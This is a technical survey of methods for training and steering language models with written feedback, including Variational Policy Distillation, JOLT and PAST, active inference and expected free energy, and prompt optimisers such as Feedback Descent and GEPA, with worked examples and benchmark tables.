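In the feedback-conditional policy, the critique is the evidence, and the model learns which answers would receive it. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) keeps success as the evidence, so the target is still the posterior over good answers, π_opt. It uses the critique to help search for those answers, approximating π_opt with a teacher q(y | x, f), which is the same model with the feedback f in its prompt.

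For any teacher,

log Z(x) ≥ E_q[ r(x, y) ] / β − KL( q ‖ π_ref )

where Z(x) is the normalising sum in the formula for the optimal policy. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. It falls short of log Z(x) by exactly KL(q ‖ π_opt), so raising it brings the teacher closer to the posterior.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and β is 0.2. Then log Z(x) is about 0.91. The next table shows the bound for teachers with different success rates, assuming each teacher keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong answers.

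| Teacher's success rate | Expected reward / β | KL from reference model | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ignores the critique) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 60% (the posterior) | 3.00 | 2.09 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 4.61 | 0.39 |

The bound is lower for the teacher that always succeeds than for the one that succeeds 40% of the time, because the first has moved too far from the reference model. By this measure, a good teacher succeeds more often than the student but still writes answers the student might have written.

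A real teacher needs the critique because without it the teacher is the same as the student, although a perfect teacher could do without one, since the posterior itself doesn't depend on the critique.

### How Variational Policy Distillation works

SDPO's teacher reads feedback only as well as the model already can. Li and colleagues argue that its advice becomes less useful as the student improves, and that a noisy critique can make the advice harmful. Variational Policy Distillation (VPD) therefore trains the teacher as well:

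1. The student writes eight attempts at each question, and a checker marks each one as a success or a failure. Each attempt also gets feedback, such as an error message or another attempt that succeeded.
2. In the teacher step (the E-step), the model learns to use the feedback to tell successful attempts from failed ones.
3. In the student step (the M-step), the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on its own attempts, as in SDPO.

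The teacher step happens once for every five student steps.

The teacher's objective has the same form as the KL-regularised objective for the student. Li and colleagues could have trained the teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the teacher would then have had to find successes by sampling. They reuse the student's attempts and give each one a score:

s(y) = β · log( q(y | x, f) / π(y | x) )

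This is β times the sum of SDPO's advantages for the tokens in the attempt. The teacher then minimises

L = −E_success[ log σ( s(y) − δ ) ] − E_failure[ log σ( δ − s(y) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and δ is halfway between the average scores of successes and failures. This is an ordinary classification loss. It is low when the feedback raises the scores of successful attempts well above those of failed ones. More familiar preference methods compare two answers to the same prompt, but here every attempt has its own feedback and so its own prompt.

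The loss applies to whole attempts, so the teacher can lower it without learning which part of an attempt was wrong. For example, the feedback "division by zero, line 73" shows that the program failed, and the teacher can lower the loss by making every line of the program a little less likely instead of singling out line 73. Li and colleagues report that the gap between the scores of successes and failures kept growing in VPD and shrank in SDPO. This is weak evidence that VPD's teacher diagnoses errors better, because VPD trains the teacher to widen this gap, and the student's results are a better test.

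### A reference model that moves

In the score above, the student's current policy replaces the fixed reference model. This keeps the teacher near what the student can already do. In an experiment on chemistry questions, using a fixed reference instead lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 76.3% and made training less stable.

The moving reference also changes the method's target. If both steps were exact, every round would multiply the student's probabilities by exp(r/β) again. With β = 0.5, a student that starts at 10% correct would reach 45% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three. The last two figures are well above the posterior for the original reference model. Repeatedly conditioning on praise has the same effect on the feedback-conditional policy.

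Li and colleagues' proof that the original objective J never falls from one round to the next doesn't hold. J includes the penalty for leaving the starting model, and the proof treats one term as constant during the student step, although that term is an average over the student's own answers. Even with exact steps, J would fall from 0.25 to 0.07 between the first and second rounds of this example, because the student moves so far from the starting model. The student's expected reward would still rise, but only exact steps guarantee that. With an imperfect teacher, the student step can make the student worse. Agrawal and colleagues show this in an example with three answers for reverse KL, the loss VPD uses for code.

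The student step also differs from the M-step of textbook EM, which would train the student on answers drawn from the teacher. Penaloza and colleagues' earlier method, π-Distill, is closer to textbook EM because its student trains on the teacher's attempts. Its teacher learns from rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the student. Penaloza and colleagues also found that models often can't make good use of extra information until they have trained with it, which supports VPD's central idea.

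### Results on code and science

Li and colleagues repeated the LiveCodeBench experiment from the SDPO paper and also used multiple-choice science questions. For the science questions, the feedback was another, successful attempt by the student. The science columns show averages over biology, chemistry, materials science and physics.

| Training | LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | Science, Qwen3-1.7B | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Olmo3-7B |
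|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.05% | 43.64% | 47.90% | 27.74% |
| GRPO | 45.61% | 69.81% | 73.11% | 65.71% |
| SDPO | 47.33% | 66.34% | 74.44% | 66.07% |
| SDPO and GRPO losses added | 47.52% | 66.63% | 73.50% | 69.14% |
| VPD | 49.62% | 74.34% | 77.15% | 70.80% |

VPD has the best average in every column. Its lead over SDPO on code is about three problems out of 131. Hübotter and colleagues' best version of SDPO reached 50.6% on the same problems. Scores from separate training runs aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that choosing a better setting for an untrained teacher can help about as much as training the teacher.

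The science results are more convincing. VPD outperforms adding the two losses together, even though both methods use the same feedback and pass-or-fail outcomes, which suggests that the separate teacher step matters. VPD leads SDPO by 8.0 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 2.7 on the 8-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with small models gaining most from learning to use feedback, although the feedback here was a worked answer, not a critique.

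In another experiment, the model wrote a critique of each failed attempt. With these critiques, VPD averaged 72.0% on the smaller Qwen model and 78.1% on the larger one, compared with 67.5% and 74.9% for SDPO. The model saw the correct answer while writing each critique, although Li and colleagues call this autonomous self-critique. It had to explain the mistake without simply stating that answer.

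VPD takes 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO, although it needs no additional attempts or checks. It is also sensitive to how often the teacher trains. On the smaller Qwen model, its average score fell from 74.3% to 70.2% with one teacher step for every student step, and to 69.3% with one teacher step for every ten student steps. GRPO scored 69.8% on this model, so almost all of VPD's advantage over GRPO depends on this setting.

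### Where plain GRPO wins

Li and colleagues also looked for settings where VPD fails. One was a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SDPO's success rate on the science questions fell to 0% within a few steps. VPD delayed the collapse and averaged 63.95%, well above the untrained model's 41.06% but below GRPO's 74.49%. A model is a poor teacher if it can't follow a prompt containing a critique, and a teacher step can't quickly fix that.

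The other setting was competition mathematics. SDPO collapsed again and VPD again delayed the collapse, but GRPO did best, reaching 83.8% on a 500-problem version of MATH. Li and colleagues suspect that even small errors in the teacher's advice do harm in mathematics, and that following the teacher token by token limits the student's exploration.

Later results suggest that the problem isn't mathematics in general. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) introduces JOLT, which trains the teacher on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the student. With a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, JOLT scored 72.1% on MATH, compared with 68.4% for GRPO and 61.2% for OPSD, whose teacher gets no such training. GRPO's score varied by 3.7 points between runs, so JOLT's lead over GRPO is uncertain, but its lead over OPSD is large.

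Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, also trained their teacher to reach correct answers while staying near the student. On three sets of competition problems, their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for OPSD and 40.5% for GRPO. The teacher saw a reference solution in the JOLT and PAST experiments, whereas VPD's teacher saw another attempt by the student, with a correct final answer but possibly flawed reasoning. This difference could explain much of the disagreement.

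JOLT can fall short on longer tasks, so training the teacher on outcomes doesn't always remove the need to train the student on them. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, JOLT scored 51.9% and GRPO scored 62.2%. A version of JOLT that also gives the student the ordinary reward scored 72.1%. That version also beat GRPO on LiveCodeBench, 49.1% to 46.1%.

### A perfect teacher can fail to teach

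Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still leave the student unchanged. Suppose an answer consists of five binary digits and is correct if all five are the same. A student that picks each digit at random succeeds once in 16 attempts on average. A teacher that has seen the student's complete attempt can copy its last digit five times, which always gives a correct answer. But the student doesn't know its last digit in advance, so at every step it sees the teacher recommend 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which is how it already chooses.

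For forward KL, Feng and colleagues show that the student learns the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the teacher might have seen. They write U for the teacher's extra information, H for the text so far, A for the teacher's next token, q_U for the teacher's prediction and q_avg for the average. The expected distance between teacher and student π then splits into two parts:

E[ KL( q_U ‖ π ) ] = I( A; U | H ) + E[ KL( q_avg ‖ π ) ]

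The first term measures how much the teacher's next token depends on information the student lacks, and training can't pass that on. Only the second term can change the student. In the example with five digits, the second term is zero. A critique of a finished program also depends on lines that the student hasn't yet written when it chooses an early token, so the student may likewise be unable to learn some of what the teacher learns from the critique.

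A low free energy therefore doesn't guarantee useful advice. Ardywibowo and colleagues start instead from the effect on the student, and ask which teacher would make the distillation update point in the same direction as the reward gradient. One sufficient answer is

q(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp( A(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where s is the text so far, a is the next token and A(s, a) is its advantage, the reward the student can expect after writing it minus the reward it can expect on average. This is the posterior formula again, applied to each token and with advantages in place of rewards. Ardywibowo and colleagues can't compute these advantages exactly, so JOLT only approximates this teacher. The guarantee also doesn't cover updates to parameters that teacher and student share.

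### What inference adds to reinforcement learning

Describing ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as inference mostly changes the terminology. Minimising the free energy with the same samples gives the same updates, so groups in which every attempt fails still provide no signal.

The inference view contributes more when there is a separate teacher. It gives the teacher an objective, penalizes moving away from the student, and explains why a higher success rate isn't always better. JOLT reaches a similar objective without the inference view, by deriving it from the reward gradient. Active inference extends the use of free energy by also scoring plans on the information they are expected to provide, which addresses the objection about exploration.

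VPD also needs a scalar reward. Its teacher learns to interpret feedback from attempts that a checker has already marked as successes or failures. In the main science experiments, Li and colleagues had to discard every question on which all eight attempts failed, because there was no successful attempt to use as feedback. Self-critique provides feedback on such questions, but the teacher still needs successes on other questions to learn what distinguishes them from failures. If a user says only that an email is too casual, VPD can't train its teacher on that comment until someone decides whether the email passed.

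## Active inference: goals written as expected observations

*Active inference* is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent has a world-model, which predicts what the agent will observe if it takes a given action, and a *goal distribution*, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. It has no separate channel for rewards. If a user comments that an email is too casual, the agent treats the comment as another observation, so the comment needs no score. The comment changes the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, just as a line in a log changes its beliefs about why a program crashed. The agent makes both updates by lowering its variational free energy.

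Lionel Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is surprising under that distribution, so the creature puts on a coat. An agent updates its beliefs to match what it perceives, and it acts to bring the world closer to its goals.

### Scoring a plan

The agent can't compute the free energy of observations it hasn't made yet, so it scores each plan by its *expected free energy*:

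G(π) = Σ_t E[ −log g(o_t) ] − Σ_t I( z_t; o_t )

Here π is the plan, o_t is the observation at step t, z_t is the hidden state at that step, and g is the goal distribution. E averages over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The first term is large when the plan leads to observations that are improbable under g. The second, I(z_t; o_t), is the information the agent expects to gain about z_t from the observation, which is the average KL divergence of its belief about z_t after the observation from its belief before. The agent chooses a plan with a low score.

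Suppose a program has crashed, and a coding agent thinks an empty input list and a wrong constant on line 20 are equally likely causes. Its goal distribution gives probability 0.9 to the message "all tests passed" and 0.01 to each of ten other messages. The agent can rerun the failing test, which will produce the same crash report in either case, or print the constant, which will reveal the cause.

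Neither step can make the tests pass, so the first term is −log 0.01, or 4.61 nats, for both. Rerunning the test gives the agent no new information, so that step's score stays at 4.61. Printing the constant raises the probability of one cause from 50% to 100%, whichever value appears. That is a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so the score falls to 3.91 and the agent prints the constant.

If the log had already made one cause 95% likely, printing the constant would yield only 0.20 nats. If the two causes were still equally likely and the agent could also try a repair for one of them, it would try the repair first. The repair would score 1.66, because it has a 50% chance of passing the tests and its result would reveal the cause just as well.

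*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) divides expected free energy into risk, ambiguity and novelty. Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the desired ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain an observation would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. When the goal concerns observations, risk plus ambiguity equals the formula above. The agent then subtracts novelty, which is the information it expects to gain about the world-model itself, such as what an unfamiliar command does.

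### What differs from maximising reward

A reward-maximising agent can have the same goals. If the utility of a run is the sum of log g(o_t) over its steps, minimising the first term of G is the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, as Levine notes, any bounded utility on observations is the logarithm of some goal distribution, up to a constant. Writing goals as a distribution doesn't settle the debate about scalar rewards, because g still assigns one number to each observation.

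Active inference adds a direct value on information, which addresses O'Donoghue and colleagues' objection about exploration. A reward maximiser can value information only as a means to reward. If it planned far enough ahead, it would print the constant because knowing the value makes the next repair more likely to work. Such planning has to consider every possible observation and every response to it, which usually takes too much computation. Levine describes the information term as a substitute that looks one step ahead and needs less computation.

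The substitute is also cruder, since it assigns 0.69 nats to resolving any question about the hidden state that has two equally likely answers, whether or not the answer affects the repair. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proposes instead valuing an answer by how much it is expected to improve the agent's final decision.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added an information bonus to the reward, but they have to choose its weight. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, argued that active inference makes such additions unnecessary. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, show that the weight is still there in another form. If g is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is a reward and τ is a constant, the first term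 becomes −r/τ. Multiplying the score by τ doesn't change which plan is best, and it gives the ordinary reward plus an information bonus with weight τ. The designer's choice of τ therefore sets both how strongly the agent prefers its goal and how much it explores.

### The dark room

One objection to active inference is that an agent that only avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine gives the two standard replies. First, the agent measures surprise against its goal distribution, so a creature that expects to be well fed would be surprised to go hungry in an empty room. Second, the agent soon has nothing left to learn there.

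The first reply is stronger, because once an agent knows its surroundings well, no plan offers much information, and only the goal distribution keeps it out of the dark room. Shrivastava and colleagues saw something similar in practice, in runs where their agents collapsed into predictable but useless behaviour.

### Where the formula comes from

The name suggests that expected free energy is just the variational free energy averaged over possible futures, but that average gives only half of it. With exact Bayesian updates, free energy equals surprise, −log p(o). Replacing the model's probability p with the goal distribution g, and averaging, gives the first term of G and no information term. The full formula for one step is

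G = E[ log q(z) − log q(z | o) − log g(o) ]

where q(z) is the belief before the observation and q(z | o) is the belief after it. The information term appears because the formula contains the old belief, although the average is over states and observations that the agent has yet to encounter. Nothing in the definition of free energy requires this. *Know You Before You Speak*, a 2026 paper on conversation, also describes the replacement of p by a preference distribution as "the central modeling step of active inference", so that part is a modelling choice too.

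Waldeck points out that expected free energy is not the variational free energy of any fixed model, because it contains the agent's own changing beliefs. He builds on a repair by de Vries and colleagues, who add *epistemic priors* to the model, extra factors that make informative actions and observations more probable. The variational free energy of the enlarged model then equals the average expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. Standard inference algorithms can therefore do the planning, but this doesn't justify valuing information, since the researchers chose the priors to produce that result. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) instead infers an agent's future observations by standard methods, without expected free energy.

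### The dispute over the free energy principle

Friston's broader claim, the *free energy principle*, is that one can describe anything that keeps itself intact, from a bacterium to a person, as minimising free energy. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues that this is a tautology, so anything that follows from it also follows directly from its premises. It could still be useful, since physicists constantly need Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities and also follows from its premises. But Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

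Byrnes gives the example of a thermostat. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Suppose the heater starts only when two thermostats both call for heat. Byrnes expects that people would work out what happens by thinking about switches and feedback, not predictions. He also objects that this use of "predict" hides the difference between a thermostat and a computer that forecasts the weather.

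His most relevant objection for learning from feedback is that changing beliefs and changing the world require different algorithms. After a failed prediction, the agent can see from the observation what it should have predicted, but after a failed action it can't see which action would have worked. A crash report, for example, fully corrects the agent's prediction of the output but doesn't supply a working program. The contrast is weaker for a critique that states the repair, because it shows what the agent should have done.

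*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends the principle as a general language for discussing agents, including future AI systems whose design is still unknown. It argues that reinforcement learning is a limiting case of active inference, and that perception and action form one coupled system even if they run on separate algorithms. It also cites an experiment, designed using ideas from active inference, in which neurons in a dish, connected to a simulated game of Pong, showed signs of learning within five minutes. This is evidence that the theory can suggest useful experiments, but not that it is necessary to explain the result.

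The reply concedes that the literature's step from the free energy principle to expected free energy is unconvincing, and treats active inference as inspired by the principle instead of derived from it. On that view, Byrnes's charge of tautology doesn't apply to active inference, because it makes specific claims about how agents should choose actions. Experiments can test whether agents that follow it do better.

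### Someone still has to choose the goals

Active inference agents generally can't learn what their goals should be, so a designer has to specify the goal distribution in advance. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers who test these agents on reinforcement learning tasks commonly treat the task's reward as the desired observation. The agent then receives reward as part of its observations, even though active inference has no separate reward channel.

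Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice of goals matters. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one, without knowing at first what their actions did. Some agents had a separate goal distribution for each step, with nearly all the probability on one square, so the designer had already done much of their planning. All ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth on. Agents that knew only the final goal learned more slowly. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, and in most episodes after that, at least 60% of them succeeded. But they found all six shortest routes and learned more about the grid.

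Goals are harder to specify over text, because a goal distribution over critiques would have to assign a probability to every comment a user might write. A designer can avoid this by defining the goal only by whether the tests pass, but then the goal distribution contains no more information than a pass-or-fail reward.

### Tests against reinforcement learning

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference had not yet produced major practical gains in reinforcement learning, and that earlier attempts had largely rediscovered known ways to reward an agent for gathering information.

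Tschantz and colleagues made one of those attempts. Their score, the *free energy of the expected future*, is the KL divergence between the future an agent predicts and a world-model biased towards what it wants. Like expected free energy, it favours plans that bring information. They tested it on simulated control tasks:

- In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the only reward is at the top. The agent solved the task in its first episode.
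- In Cup Catch, where random movements often find the reward, it did about as well as agents that ignored information.
- On two tasks for a simulated running animal, with frequent rewards, it needed considerably less practice than SAC, a standard algorithm that learns without a world-model.
- In a maze without rewards, it explored much more than an agent that moved at random.

This pattern is consistent with information mattering mainly when rewards are hard to find. But each result comes from only four or five runs, and random movement is a weak baseline in the maze.

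Many later agents dropped the information term. According to Nuijten and de Vries, one approach from 2021 sets the goal with an image of the desired outcome and has no information term. *Contrastive active inference*, by Mazzaglia and colleagues, also from 2021, presents an agent that learns its own world-model. Results for agents without an information term can show the value of stating goals flexibly, but not the value of seeking information.

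DAIF, a method from Akgül and colleagues, also lacks an explicit expected free energy. It adds ideas from active inference to *distributional* reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of future rewards instead of just their average. They ranked it against three or four other methods on 19 control tasks, with 1 as the best rank. For final performance, DAIF's average rank was 1.6 on soft robots (the next-best method averaged 2.0), 1.5 on simulated walking and similar tasks (next best 2.6), and 2.0 when the agent saw only images (next best 2.8). Ranks don't show how large the leads were. DAIF took only about 12% more computing time than a version without the active inference component. Its gains probably come from grouping similar situations together, because on a simpler test it beat ordinary distributional learning only when such grouping was possible.

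Nuijten and de Vries provide the clearest test of the information term. Their agent starts without data, learns a world-model, and plans by minimising a version of expected free energy. The four tasks are to swing up a pendulum, drive up a hill, swing a two-part arm (the acrobot) above a line, and balance a pole on a cart. Rewards appear only near the goal. The table shows how much of the tenth episode each agent spent at the goal, averaged over ten runs.

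| Agent | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 75% | 38% | 21% | 89% |
| Same agent without information terms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| PETS | 0% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| PETS with information bonus | 27% | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| MBPO | 23% | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Random actions | 3% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

PETS plans with a learned world-model, and MBPO uses one to generate training data for its policy. Without the information terms, the active inference agent did worse than random actions on three tasks. It didn't predict that any plan would reach the goal, so it rated all plans equally and stayed near its starting point. On the cart-pole task, where random movements easily find the goal, the information terms made no difference.

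The comparison with PETS is weaker evidence about the value of the information terms. On the cart-pole, the agent without them scored 89% and PETS scored 42%, so Nuijten and de Vries's world model or planner must be better for other reasons. Some of their lead over PETS with a bonus on the other tasks may have the same cause. The mountain car result is barely above random. The researchers chose this measure after the runs. By their original count of successes, the lead over PETS with a bonus was significant on the mountain car but not on the acrobot.

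The active inference agent needed less tuning than PETS. It worked with the same goal distribution on all four tasks, while the best weight for PETS's bonus was 10, 1, 0.1 and 0 on the four tasks. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right balance between the information terms and the preference to shift on larger problems, because only the information terms grow with the number of things the agent observes.

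### Language models and written feedback

There is far less evidence on language-model agents, and the most direct tests use short, truthful answers instead of critiques or logs. Dutta and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, identify a hidden item among up to 300 by asking about one property at a time. The models steadily narrowed down the candidates but asked more questions than an optimal strategy would. They chose the questions themselves, so the result shows that their questioning could improve, but not that active inference would improve it.

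In a second experiment, a model had to write a product description without knowing the tone, length and format that a simulated user wanted. It could ask about each, but each successive question used more tokens. A rule chose which questions to ask based on expected information per token. With the rule's best settings, 37.5% of descriptions passed an automatic check, compared with 4.2% when the model asked nothing. But the researchers had given format the most weight and tone the least, and the check didn't cover tone. With these weights and token counts, the rule asks about format and then length on every task, so a fixed script with those two questions would have done just as well.

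Their third experiment chose among six prompts for multiple-choice questions by combining expected information with expected gains in accuracy. The researchers set a schedule that lowered the weight on information over time, so this version also needed an explicit exploration weight.

Other work uses the formula in settings closer to real feedback. *Know You Before You Speak* scores a language model's possible next moves in a conversation partly by what the user's reply should reveal about them. *Resilient by Design* (2025) describes an agent that infers faults in a network of computers and picks the repair with the lowest expected free energy. Possible repairs include reloading a device's firmware and moving its work elsewhere. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), a language model explains the behaviour of an agent that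 tracks electricity demand. By the paper's own account, active inference is "not load-bearing for the results", since any agent with explicit beliefs would have served.

To apply expected free energy to critiques, an agent would have to predict which critiques each possible answer might receive and how each critique would change its beliefs. Training a model to predict critiques, as Song and colleagues did, could help with the first prediction. The second is harder because a language model doesn't keep an explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities. Dutta and colleagues could calculate information exactly only because their hidden items came from a fixed table and every answer was true.

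## Rewriting prompts and programs from logs, with the model unchanged

Language models can keep notes on what a log shows, even though they don't keep explicit beliefs that the log could update. For example, after a crash caused by an empty list, a coding agent can add "check for empty lists before dividing" to its instructions and use them on its next run. The model's parameters stay the same. This method works for anything written as text, including a program or the formula of a molecule, as long as an evaluator can judge each version.

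The main ideas come from three earlier methods. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, has an agent write a short reflection on each failed attempt and read it before trying again. TextGrad, from 2024, passes critiques backwards through a system with several components, much as training passes gradients back through a network's layers. Trace, also from 2024, records how a program's steps depend on each other as it runs, and gives this record to a language model that edits the program's code or prompts.

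### Feedback Descent

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, use a simple loop:

1. A language model reads the current best version and the stored feedback, then proposes a new version.
2. An evaluator compares the new version with the current best, picks one and explains why.
3. The explanation joins the stored feedback, whichever version won.
4. If the new version won, it becomes the current best.

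The loop then repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until progress stops. When a proposal is rejected, the reason can still help improve the next one. TextGrad, by contrast, bases each new proposal only on the latest version.

In the main experiment, the model designed molecules to bind to a target protein. Their score is

score = −(docking energy) − 10 · (1 − drug-likeness)

Docking energy is a simulator's estimate of how strongly the molecule binds, and lower values mean stronger binding. Drug-likeness runs from 0 to 1. Stanford AI Lab compares two molecules. The one without an amine has a docking energy of −6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, so it scores 6.8 − 1.76 = 5.04. The other, a common heart drug called metoprolol, scores 7.1 − 2.86 = 4.24. The editor sees both the scores and their breakdown.

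The table shows average scores over six target proteins. REINVENT is a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules, and the next two methods are specialised optimisers that work directly on a molecule's structure.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TextGrad | 7.89 |
| REINVENT | 8.90 |
| Genetic algorithm on molecular graphs | 9.10 |
| Bayesian optimisation on molecular graphs | 9.46 |
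| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Feedback Descent, told only which molecule is better | 8.17 |
| Feedback Descent, with explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| Many independent proposals without feedback | 8.13 |

Feedback Descent also beat the best of 260,155 molecules in a standard database on three of the six targets. According to Stanford AI Lab, it needed on average 3.8 times fewer docking calculations than REINVENT.

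The explanations matter, because without them the same loop did worse than REINVENT. But the evaluator's explanations also include comparisons between each candidate and known active compounds, which REINVENT doesn't see, so part of the advantage may come from this extra chemical knowledge. The scores are also simulated, so they don't show that the molecules would bind in a laboratory.

Mistakes in the feedback can lower scores considerably. When Lee and colleagues shuffled a quarter of the explanations, the score on one target fell from 10.19 to 8.16, below REINVENT's 9.05. On two of the three targets they tested, shuffling a quarter did more damage than shuffling half, although they describe the decline as graceful. Such uneven results make it hard to say how much error the method can tolerate.

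They also offer a theoretical reason for expecting explanations to help. Suppose each explanation points, on average, in the direction that improves quality fastest. After T steps, the expected gap to the best possible quality is then at most

( 1 − μα² / ( L(α² + σ²) ) )^T

times the initial gap. Here α measures how strongly the explanations point in the right direction and σ how noisy they are, while L and μ describe the shape of the quality function. The number of dimensions d, roughly the number of independent ways to change the design, doesn't appear in the bound. If a learner instead picks the best of N random designs, the gap shrinks only as N^(−2/d). With 20 dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as many designs.

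The comparison with random sampling makes learning from scores look worse than it is, because random sampling uses scores poorly. On smooth problems, a learner that estimates the right direction from the scores of small changes needs only about d times as many evaluations as one that is given the direction. The theorem also assumes that the explanations are right on average, so it can't show that a real evaluator's advice will help.

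### GEPA

Many systems call a language model several times, with a different prompt for each step. A system that answers questions from documents might search once, summarise the results, search again and then write an answer. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that improves all these prompts while keeping a varied pool of candidates. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts, and each round has four steps:

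1. GEPA picks a candidate and runs it on a few training tasks, recording every step. An evaluator returns a score and text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements.
2. GEPA chooses one of the prompts. A language model reads that prompt, the execution traces and the feedback, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
3. The system runs the same tasks with the new prompt.
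4. If the average score improves, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation tasks.

A search that always edits the current best candidate can get stuck, because that candidate may have little room for improvement while a weaker one contains a useful idea. GEPA therefore looks for the best candidates on each validation task. Suppose candidate A solves tasks 1 and 2, B solves only task 3, and C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks A to edit two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each does best. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best candidate.

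The resulting prompts contain general advice as well as examples. In a question-answering system, the original prompt for the second search just asked for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version includes advice to search for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the system should search for the region.

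The next table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several documents, IFBench tests whether a system follows instructions precisely, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without revealing private information. The other two benchmarks are in mathematics. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

| | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math |
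|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 |
| Feedback Descent | 60.0 | 60.0 | 38.8 | 90.9 | – | – |
| Rollouts used by GEPA | 6,871 | 7,051 | 3,593 | 2,426 | 1,839 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over the whole budget, GEPA used about six times fewer rollouts than GRPO on average. It used most of them for validation and found its best prompts with between 79 and 737 training rollouts.

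The largest gains are on the two document benchmarks, where a sentence about what to search for next can fix a recurring mistake. GRPO did better on AIME, where a single sentence is unlikely to help in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues, more generally, that strong results from few rollouts may reflect richer feedback or a task that suits a short instruction.

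Small differences between prompt optimisers also deserve caution. On IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues reported 52.7 for GEPA and 49.2 for MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) ran the same published prompts five times and got averages of 50.8 for GEPA and 51.6 for MIPROv2. In their own method, ReAPO, an agent inspects the failures, edits the prompts, and goes back to an earlier version if the score drops. Without a pool of candidates, ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of six benchmarks with two to seven times fewer rollouts, so GEPA's varied pool may matter less when the editor can investigate failures itself.

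GEPA can also search for better programs. In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote low-level code for an AMD chip, and GEPA used compiler errors to look up relevant passages in technical manuals. The resulting programs averaged 30.5% utilization of the chip's vector hardware, compared with 4.3% when GPT-4o revised its code up to ten times without GEPA.

### Raw logs, summaries or scores

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares letting an editor read the complete log of an attempt, a summary of it, or only the score. The editor rewrites a model's *harness*, the code that controls what information is stored, retrieved and put in the model's prompt. It is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and can search a folder containing the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier harness before writing a new version.

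In the experiment, a fixed model classified texts, for example by matching a case description to a criminal charge. Each editor could see the code and scores of earlier harnesses. The table shows the accuracy of the harnesses each editor wrote.

| What the editor saw besides code | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and a model's summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
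| Scores and raw execution traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

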